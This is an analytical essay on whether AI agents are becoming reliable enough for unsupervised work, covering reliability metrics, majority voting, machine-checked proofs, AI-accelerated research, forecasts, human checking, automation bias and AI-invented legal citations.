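The agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. To measure this, the researchers pair every success with every failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50 percent. An agent can be well calibrated and still lack this ability. If it succeeds on 70 percent of its tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

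If an agent's doubts fall mostly on the tasks it gets wrong, a company can use the confident results and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Otherwise, the company has to check everything or accept the errors. The lack of progress on GAIA is therefore better evidence that reliability will improve slowly than the variation in the order of actions is.

### Whether the scores hide progress

Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. A critic can say that this design makes slow progress on the metrics likely. Suppose an older model succeeds on 40 percent of tasks in their original wording and 36 percent after rewording, and a newer one succeeds on 80 and 72 percent. The newer model succeeds on twice as many reworded tasks, but both score 0.9 for robustness to wording.

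Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan answer in *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier draft of the study, that accuracy concerns how often a system fails, while reliability concerns the nature of the failures. They chose the metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice. This answers the charge of bias, but the reliability score still doesn't measure how much dependable work an agent can do. By that standard, the newer model in the example has improved a great deal.

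Outcome consistency is also not fully separate from accuracy. An agent with accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.64 at an accuracy of 10 percent, zero at 50 percent, 0.64 at 90 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. A model that goes from failing almost everything to succeeding about half the time can therefore become less consistent as it gets better. This may partly explain why small models scored well on consistency and why two years of progress improved it little. If so, consistency should rise as models approach 100 percent accuracy on these tasks.

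Consistency of method is another weak point. An auditor may want an agent to follow the same steps each time, but a customer who gets the right refund doesn't care what order the agent looked things up in. The researchers agree that how much consistency matters depends on the job. They note that a brainstorming tool that always gave the same ideas would be useless, and suggest that users leave out or reweight the metrics that don't matter to them.

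The standard score includes all of them, however. An agent could succeed every time under all conditions, and correctly predict that it will, but score 0.5 for consistency of method and 0.5 for consistency of cost. Its consistency score would be 0.67 and its overall reliability 0.89, although it never fails. A reliability score of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that an agent fails 11 percent of the time, and the number of nines in a score shouldn't be interpreted as it would be in a success rate.

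The study also tested agents on only two sets of tasks, with one way of running them on each. The researchers acknowledge that other software around the same models could give quite different results, and they plan to test Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that changed Karpathy's mind. Their settings may have made the agents look better in one respect, because a model can need more randomness than they allowed to reach its highest accuracy.

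Errors in the test can also distort the results. Agents looked better calibrated and safer on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50, because a faulty answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys probably didn't cause the low consistency.

The small number of runs is a larger limitation for the debate about nines. Each model made five attempts at 26 tasks, or 130 runs. By the rule that Lijo applies, a company needs about 3,000 checked outputs without an error to show 99.9 percent success. The study can compare agents that fail often, but it can't show how close any agent is to 99.9 percent on a routine job, or how quickly agents are approaching that level.

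The *Key Findings* summary on the Princeton project's website concludes that scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem. The results do show that bigger models are not better in every respect. But calibration and rule-following improved a lot while models were growing, and the paper suggests that developers may have trained for them deliberately. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the companies are secretive. If training did produce those gains, it might also improve consistency once developers aim for it.

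### Three to five nines

Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that high accuracy would make everything else irrelevant, since a model that is always right is also consistent and can be fully confident without ever being wrong. They accept this for perfect accuracy but say that current models are far from it on realistic tests. They expect that gap to remain because researchers keep designing harder tests.

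The last part of this reply is weak when applied to the economy. A harder test doesn't make invoices harder to process, so a model may do badly on the newest benchmark and still be close to perfect on work that employs millions of people.

In the essay, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that AI working alone where mistakes are serious needs three to five nines of accuracy (99.9 to 99.999 percent) before reliability stops being an issue. They don't believe that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

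They present the threshold as a judgment and don't derive it. Under the simple break-even rule for unreviewed use, three nines are enough if an error costs up to 1,000 times what the AI saves on a task, and five nines are enough if it costs up to 100,000 times as much. If the AI saves $20 per task, those limits are $20,000 and $2 million. This is a reasonable range for serious mistakes, but plenty of office work involves smaller ones.

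The claim also concerns only the accuracy at which a company could ignore how and when the AI fails. Below that level, an agent could still work alone if its failures were mild, or if it flagged and handed over the cases it was likely to get wrong. An agent that is 99% accurate and gives good warnings might be safer than one that is 99.9% accurate and gives no warnings.

How long the remaining nines will take depends on whether reliability keeps rising at the same rate. The essay notes that if it did, agents would reach 100 percent in about three years. It rejects this projection because, as Karpathy also expects, each tenfold cut in unreliability is likely to be about as hard as the one before.

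Suppose a system's success rate rose from 80 to 90 percent over the past three years. If the trend is linear, the rate will reach 100 percent in three more years. But if each additional nine of reliability (from 90 to 99 percent, then to 99.9 percent) takes the same effort, the failure rate halves every three years. The success rate then reaches 95 percent in three years, 99.9 percent in about 20, and 99.999 percent in about 40.

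These two futures are hard to tell apart from the past record. Halfway through the three years, the success rate would have been 85 percent on the straight line and 85.9 percent on the other curve, a difference that a study of this size could easily miss. But there are other reasons to doubt the straight line. It can't continue past 100 percent, and it implies that removing the last failure in a thousand is a hundred times easier than going from 80 to 90 percent, which is hard to believe of a system with a long tail of unusual cases.

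But progress can be fast even if each nine takes the same effort. In this example a nine takes about ten years, while at Tesla it took two or two and a half. At Tesla's pace, the same system would go from 90 to 99.9 percent in three to five years. The case for slow progress therefore requires an estimate of how much effort a nine takes, as well as the assumption that this effort stays constant. The Princeton study doesn't provide that estimate, because its overall score is not a failure rate and its tests are too small to measure the later nines.

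In the essay, Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general methods will improve agents in every respect or whether each aspect of reliability will need separate, painstaking work. They admit that reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. They also suggest that the gap between accuracy and reliability may be one reason agents have affected jobs only gradually despite high test scores, but they stress that it isn't the only one.

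### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor treat reliability as part of a larger argument about how technologies spread, which they made in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They call AI "normal" to reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

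Rabanser and colleagues explain that, in this account, unreliability is an obstacle to turning a new ability into a dependable product, which has to happen before the ability can affect the economy. After that, people and organizations still have to change how they work. A hospital with a perfectly reliable diagnostic system would need to decide who is responsible for the system's diagnoses, retrain its staff and agree on new payments with insurers.

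Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced STABL, a nonprofit research organization to study what holds back AI's effects on society. They describe advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology, but they expect the pace of transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast AI's abilities improve.

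They place their view on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential to transform society seriously and one for taking the obstacles seriously. They write that many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, and expect superintelligence to remove them. The three authors want to take both seriously. They also list the prospect of AI improving itself among the subjects on which society needs evidence.

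Rapid progress in AI would count less against this position than against the march of nines. If agents gained three nines in two years, Karpathy's experience at Tesla would have been a poor guide, but Kapoor and colleagues could still expect a slow transformation because organizations change slowly. For the same reason, a slow transformation would not show that they and Rabanser were right about reliability. If a five-nines invoice system went on sale in 2028 and companies took ten years to reorganize their accounts departments around it, errors would not have caused the delay.

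## The view that errors are falling fast and need not reach zero

People can expect AI to transform the economy soon without believing that it will stop making mistakes. They can point out that human workers make mistakes too, and that extra computing power and automatic checks can keep an AI's mistakes out of the final result. Some also expect AI to speed up AI research, where a failed attempt usually does little harm. Different people make these arguments, and one can accept some without accepting the others.

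Errors have also fallen quickly, at least in programming. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The failure rate therefore fell threefold, from 74 to 24 percent, which is about half a nine. At that pace a nine would take about a year, compared with the 20 to 30 months that Karpathy's team at Tesla needed. But Claude had not yet reached its first nine, or 90 percent success, on these tasks. METR's time horizons have also grown fast, but neither trend shows how long it takes to go from 99 to 99.9 percent.

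### Comparison with human error

An AI that replaces a clerk only has to do as well as the clerk. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza and colleagues pooled measurements from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. People who typed data into a database got 0.29 percent of the entries wrong. Typing everything twice and comparing the versions cut this to 0.14 percent. People who picked out particular facts from medical records got 6.57 percent wrong.

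Even at the typists' low error rate, about 14 percent of forms with 50 entries will contain a mistake. Error rates are higher in spreadsheets. Raymond Panko reviewed the research in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* and concluded that even carefully built spreadsheets have errors in 1 percent or more of their formulas.

By this standard, AI needs about two and a half nines to replace a typist and little more than one to replace a person who extracts facts from medical records. Rabanser and colleagues suggest three to five nines for unsupervised work in which mistakes are serious. Some important human work is evidently less reliable than that.

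But an AI's errors may be harder to catch than those of a clerk with the same error rate. Clerks make familiar mistakes, such as swapping two digits, and firms have designed their checks to catch them. An AI may instead invent a plausible entry that passes those checks.

Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose a tax rule changes, and 1,000 offices each have a clerk with a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding it. About ten offices will get it wrong. If all the offices instead use one model with the same 1 percent chance of error, there is a 99 percent chance that no office gets it wrong and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of errors is the same, but an error by the model affects a hundred times as many offices as the usual ten. However, the developer can correct the model for every office at once, while each clerk has to learn separately.

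### Buying reliability with computing power

Running an AI several times and taking the most common answer can make it more reliable. If each try is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three tries is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2 percent. The majority of five is right 99.1 percent of the time.

If the model makes the same mistake on every try, extra tries add nothing. Most real cases probably lie between this and fully independent tries. The middle column of the table assumes that the model makes the same mistake on every try for 5 percent of tasks, that its tries on the other tasks are independent, and that its overall success rate is still 90 percent.

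| Number of tries | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% | 90% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 95.0% | 90% |

If errors are partly shared, no number of votes can raise the success rate above 95 percent. Voting can also lower accuracy on tasks that a model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, a majority vote of three attempts is right only 35 percent of the time.

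Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to a much longer task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate soon fell to zero with more disks.

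MAKER used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each vote on a move. Each call gave the model a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in these cases.

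If the model is right with probability p, and its wrong answers are all the same, the first answer to lead by k votes is correct with probability p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k). At 99.9 percent accuracy per vote, requiring a lead of three votes reduces errors to about one in a billion moves. The chance of completing a million moves without an error is then about 99.9 percent, compared with practically zero without voting.

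Longer tasks need few extra votes. Under the same assumptions, a task of a billion moves would need a lead of four votes instead of three, so each move would cost only about a third more. A cheap model can therefore be a better choice than a more accurate one. Among the proprietary models that Meyerson and colleagues compared, o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole task.

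MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, but the puzzle is unusually easy to divide and check. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to plan anything. Every move is the same kind of step, and a short description of the disks gives the model nearly everything it needs to choose the next one. All correct answers to a step are identical, so a program can count the votes. The researchers also knew the right answer at every step, which let them measure the error rate in advance and work out how large a lead in votes an answer needed. They acknowledge that one could write a program to solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, as distinct from having the insight to make one.

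Even on this puzzle, the errors were not fully independent. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs never failed on the same move. But in the full run, before the researchers removed the overlong and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than independent errors would explain. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

Office work has fewer steps like these. A tax preparer may have to decide whether a trip counts as business travel. If the model misunderstands the rule, its copies will vote for the same wrong answer. Voting also can't fix a bad plan, and only makes the system follow it more reliably. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks people or models can divide into small enough steps. In early experiments, they had models break up long multiplications themselves, and the results were promising. But multiplication, too, has a single right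 answer.

### Work that a machine can check

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. A dependable automatic check removes this requirement. If each try has an independent 10 percent chance of producing a correct solution, 50 tries have a 99.5 percent chance of producing at least one, and the check will pick it out.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann applies this to software in *Prediction* (2025). He thinks AI should write proofs that its code is correct. It "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he says, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. The checker is a small, verified program. He would rather use AI-written code that comes with such a proof than code written by hand.

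The quality of the check then matters more than the quality of the model. Suppose a model is right 10 percent of the time, and a check passes every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 right and nine wrong answers pass, so about 92 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the check instead passes only one wrong answer in a million, more than 99.999 percent of the accepted answers from the same model are right.

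Proofs about software are much older than language models. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a program from 2005 that translates C code into processor instructions. But such proofs took more work than most projects could manage. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Kleppmann predicts that AI will make such proofs much cheaper, and that people will then be able to verify far more software. The Riemann proof shows that AI can already write very long computer-checked proofs, at least in mathematics.

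A proof establishes only the stated property, under the stated assumptions. For example, a proof might show that a payroll program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof wouldn't cover larger inputs, and the program could still pay the wrong person.

The statement of the property can also be wrong. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. A person still has to decide what the program should do and whether the specification requires it. That takes judgment, but it is usually much less work than reading all the code.

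The main objection, which Marcus also raised about the Riemann proof, is that much work is hard to check. A firm may need years to find out whether it hired the right manager, and a lawyer may never learn whether another clause would have got the client a better deal. Optimists can reply that people will reorganize work to make it checkable once that becomes profitable, as Kleppmann expects in software. People can also do the checking themselves. It is unclear how much of the economy automatic checks could cover, and this argument alone doesn't show that AI could transform all of it.

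### AI research as a faster route

Even if AI is too unreliable for most jobs today, it might transform the economy by first helping to build better AI. Research can tolerate many errors. If an AI proposes 100 ways to make a model train faster and 99 don't work, the company can keep the one that does.

Some of this work is also easy to check. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A computer can time the new code automatically, so it doesn't matter how many slower versions the model wrote along the way.

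The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

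The public part of the estimate uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

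METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Readers can't check most of METR's case, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it said this evidence could help other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

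*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the removed material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but readers have to trust it on that too.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold speedup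 requires the equivalent of four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current multiple is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Other evidence points to smaller gains outside Anthropic. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to suspect that even this was too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity.

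### Why research still needs judgment

Failed attempts are harmless only if someone recognizes them. A bug in a test can make a worse model look better, and a team may then build on the mistake for months. Big experiments are also expensive, so a company can't try every idea and needs someone with good judgment to choose. The people who direct the research still do much of the work of catching mistakes and choosing experiments. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

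They also report METR's warning that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. If so, AI could be improving fastest on tasks where reliability matters least because a check already catches the errors, whereas the skeptics' argument is about work with no such check.

Faster research would still weaken the argument that each nine takes too long. If research on reliability also doubled in speed, and each nine took as much work as at Tesla, a nine would take 10 to 15 months instead of 20 to 30. Four more nines would take about three to five years, and less if the acceleration continued. But METR measured benchmark scores, not failure rates in ordinary jobs, so the equal benefit to reliability is an assumption.

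### Forecasts after the assessment

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts five days after METR published the assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

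They estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Simply extending the recent trend gave July or September 2027. Other simple methods gave dates as late as mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit the new speedup, gave February 2027.

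These methods are not independent of each other or of METR. The group says the assessment was the biggest reason it changed its mind, so the forecasts add little evidence that METR was right. The forecasts are also volatile, since in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

Their forecasts have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. By November 2026 they thought the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

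Others who take rapid progress seriously are less confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than a 50 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

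A superhuman AI researcher could still be an unreliable accountant, because it would only have to produce more good research than people do, however many of its experiments failed. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would have to be dependable at accounting, surgery and everything else in which failures count against an expert. The forecast that such an AI could arrive within months of a superhuman AI researcher therefore assumes that superhuman AI researchers will solve the reliability problem quickly, including in work that no machine can check.

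## The view that human checking makes unreliable AI useful

A business can use an AI that makes mistakes if people can catch the mistakes cheaply enough. People who hold this view accept that someone has to check the work, but deny that checking makes the gains small or distant.

Programming is their main example. A coding agent changes a program, and a programmer reads the change, runs tests on it, and accepts, corrects or discards it. The tests catch many mistakes automatically, and the programmer can undo a bad change by restoring an earlier version. Programmers seem to value AI tools a lot. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep access to AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence.

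### What checking costs

The gain from a checked draft is the time the draft saves, minus the time spent checking it, minus the average time spent redoing bad drafts. Suppose a draft saves 60 minutes, checking takes 20, and a person has to redo one draft in ten, which takes 60 minutes. The net saving is 60 − 20 − 6, or 34 minutes per draft. If checking takes 50 minutes and one draft in four has to be redone, the result is 60 − 50 − 15, a loss of 5 minutes per draft.

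In this example, using the AI and checking its work saves time on average if the AI's success rate is higher than the checking time as a share of the whole job. For a 60-minute job, the AI has to succeed more than a third of the time if checking takes 20 minutes, and more than 83 percent of the time if checking takes 50. An AI that fails often can still be useful in a job that is quick to check.

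These figures assume that the checker catches every bad draft. If the checker misses one bad draft in five, and each missed one takes ten hours to fix later, the saving falls from 34 minutes to about 23. It disappears if the checker misses more than about 63 percent of the bad drafts.

### Ways to divide the work

Under the strictest arrangement, the agent stops before every action, such as a payment, message or command, and waits for a person to approve it. This suits actions that nobody can undo, but the person has to stay available, and the agent can't work faster than the person can approve.

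A firm can instead review a sample, for example by having a clerk read one in ten of the invoices the AI has processed. This shows roughly how often the AI is wrong and exposes recurring mistakes, but it misses most one-off mistakes.

Under escalation, the AI finishes the cases it is confident about and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Remote help is similar, but the system contacts a person partway through a job when it gets stuck, as Waymo's driverless cars do. One helper can serve many systems if each can recognize when it needs help and wait safely for an answer.

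The table compares some of these arrangements for 1,000 invoices, 50 of which the AI gets wrong. It assumes that a clerk takes six minutes per invoice and catches every mistake on the invoices they read.

| What the clerk reads | Clerk's time | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 hours | 50 |
| Every invoice | 100 hours | 0 |
| A random 100 invoices | 10 hours | 45 |
| The 100 invoices the AI is least sure about, if these include 80 percent of its mistakes | 10 hours | 10 |

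Escalation removes four-fifths of the mistakes and takes a tenth of the clerk's time, but only because the AI flags the invoices it is likely to have got wrong. Given the results of Rabanser and colleagues, escalation may be ready for customer service before it is ready for general assistant work.

The AI assigned fairly high confidence to the ten remaining mistakes, so nobody will find them unless the firm also reviews a sample of the high-confidence cases.

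### Trials with programmers

The best-known trial of AI with human checking found that using AI took more time than it saved. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real tasks, such as fixing bugs, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each of the 246 tasks. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

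Programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

Checking the AI's work contributed to the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, which is about 11 minutes on a job that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. They also spent time writing instructions for the AI and waiting for its answers.

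The programmers knew their projects unusually well, so an AI draft saved them less time than it would save a newcomer. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards and many unwritten conventions that the AI didn't know. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new programmers needed 4 percent less (confidence interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial does not establish that AI saved time.

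METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Tasks also became difficult to time, because programmers worked on something else while an agent was running.

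A reanalysis of the data gives this explanation some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Much of the data probably also predates the improvement in coding agents that changed Karpathy's mind in December 2025.

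Programmers' own estimates are much higher, but they are hard to trust. The median respondent to METR's 2026 survey reported working three times as fast with AI. The first trial showed that programmers could misjudge the effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey.

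Faster programmers can also leave more checking for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per change had grown several times faster than their output.

Growth rates can exaggerate the added reviewing time. If a programmer's weekly reviewing doubles from two hours to four, the increase is only two hours, while a 10 percent gain in output over a 40-hour week equals four extra hours of work. The rise in incidents per change is more worrying, because it suggests more mistakes were getting past the reviewers. Dubach puts the productivity gain for whole organizations at roughly 10 percent, far below what individual programmers report.

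### Radiologists working with AI

The evidence is better in breast screening. In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, because one often misses cancers that the other sees. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could safely replace some of these second readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

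The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer on each scan, sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. About 90 percent of scans went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, consistent with the 44 percent fall in workload that the trial measured.

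*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Because AI could also cause radiologists to overlook some cancers, Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other.

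That difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it did, because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18 percent increase. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent, and was equally good at clearing women who didn't have cancer. The trial did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

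MASAI also shows how a human check limits the savings, because AI can't cut the number of readings by more than half as long as one radiologist looks at every scan. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI, and with AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). If such results hold up, a human reading of every scan may add little to the number of cancers found.

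Human checking has helped less with open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half the doctors had access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors with access to it made little use of its better answers.

Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how much work checking takes. When AI marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at that spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation, though it is consistent with the fact that a draft saves no time if checking it takes as long as doing the job.

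An earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments suggests that the doctors' result was not unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person who is worse at a task than the AI will often overrule it when it is right.

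These experiments used older systems, and many tested quick decisions, where humans and AI together did worse than they did at creating text or images. But if the pattern holds, better AI will increase the number of jobs in which a human check makes the results worse.

### Trusting the machine too much

People can also fail to overrule an AI when it is wrong. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it is called automation bias. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

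When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists the figures were 19.8 and 79.7 percent. If a checker missed 80 percent of mistakes, the 34-minute saving in the earlier example would become a loss. But the experiment probably overstates the problem, because its suggestions were wrong far more often than those of clinical systems, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

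An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests a weakness in any arrangement where people look mainly at what the AI flags.

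Training may not solve the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

Checking is still useful despite automation bias, since MASAI's radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. But each hour of checking becomes less valuable as AI improves. If an AI makes mistakes on 5 percent of cases and an alert reviewer catches 71 percent of them, 1.45 mistakes per 100 cases get through. If the AI's error rate falls to 2 percent and the reviewer relaxes and catches only 39 percent, 1.22 get through. Fewer mistakes get through, but the reviewer now catches 0.78 per 100 cases instead of 3.55, for the same amount of reading.

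People who rely on AI may lose some of the skill they need to check its work. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who search the colon for growths that can turn into cancer. They found such growths in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. Changes in the mix of patients could also explain the drop, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

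### Invented citations in court

Lawyers are supposed to check every case they cite, so court filings show what can happen when people skip a required check. Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. He had found 2,334 such decisions by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

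The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted the American decisions in the database that involve lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October 12. An error rate can't be calculated from these counts, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

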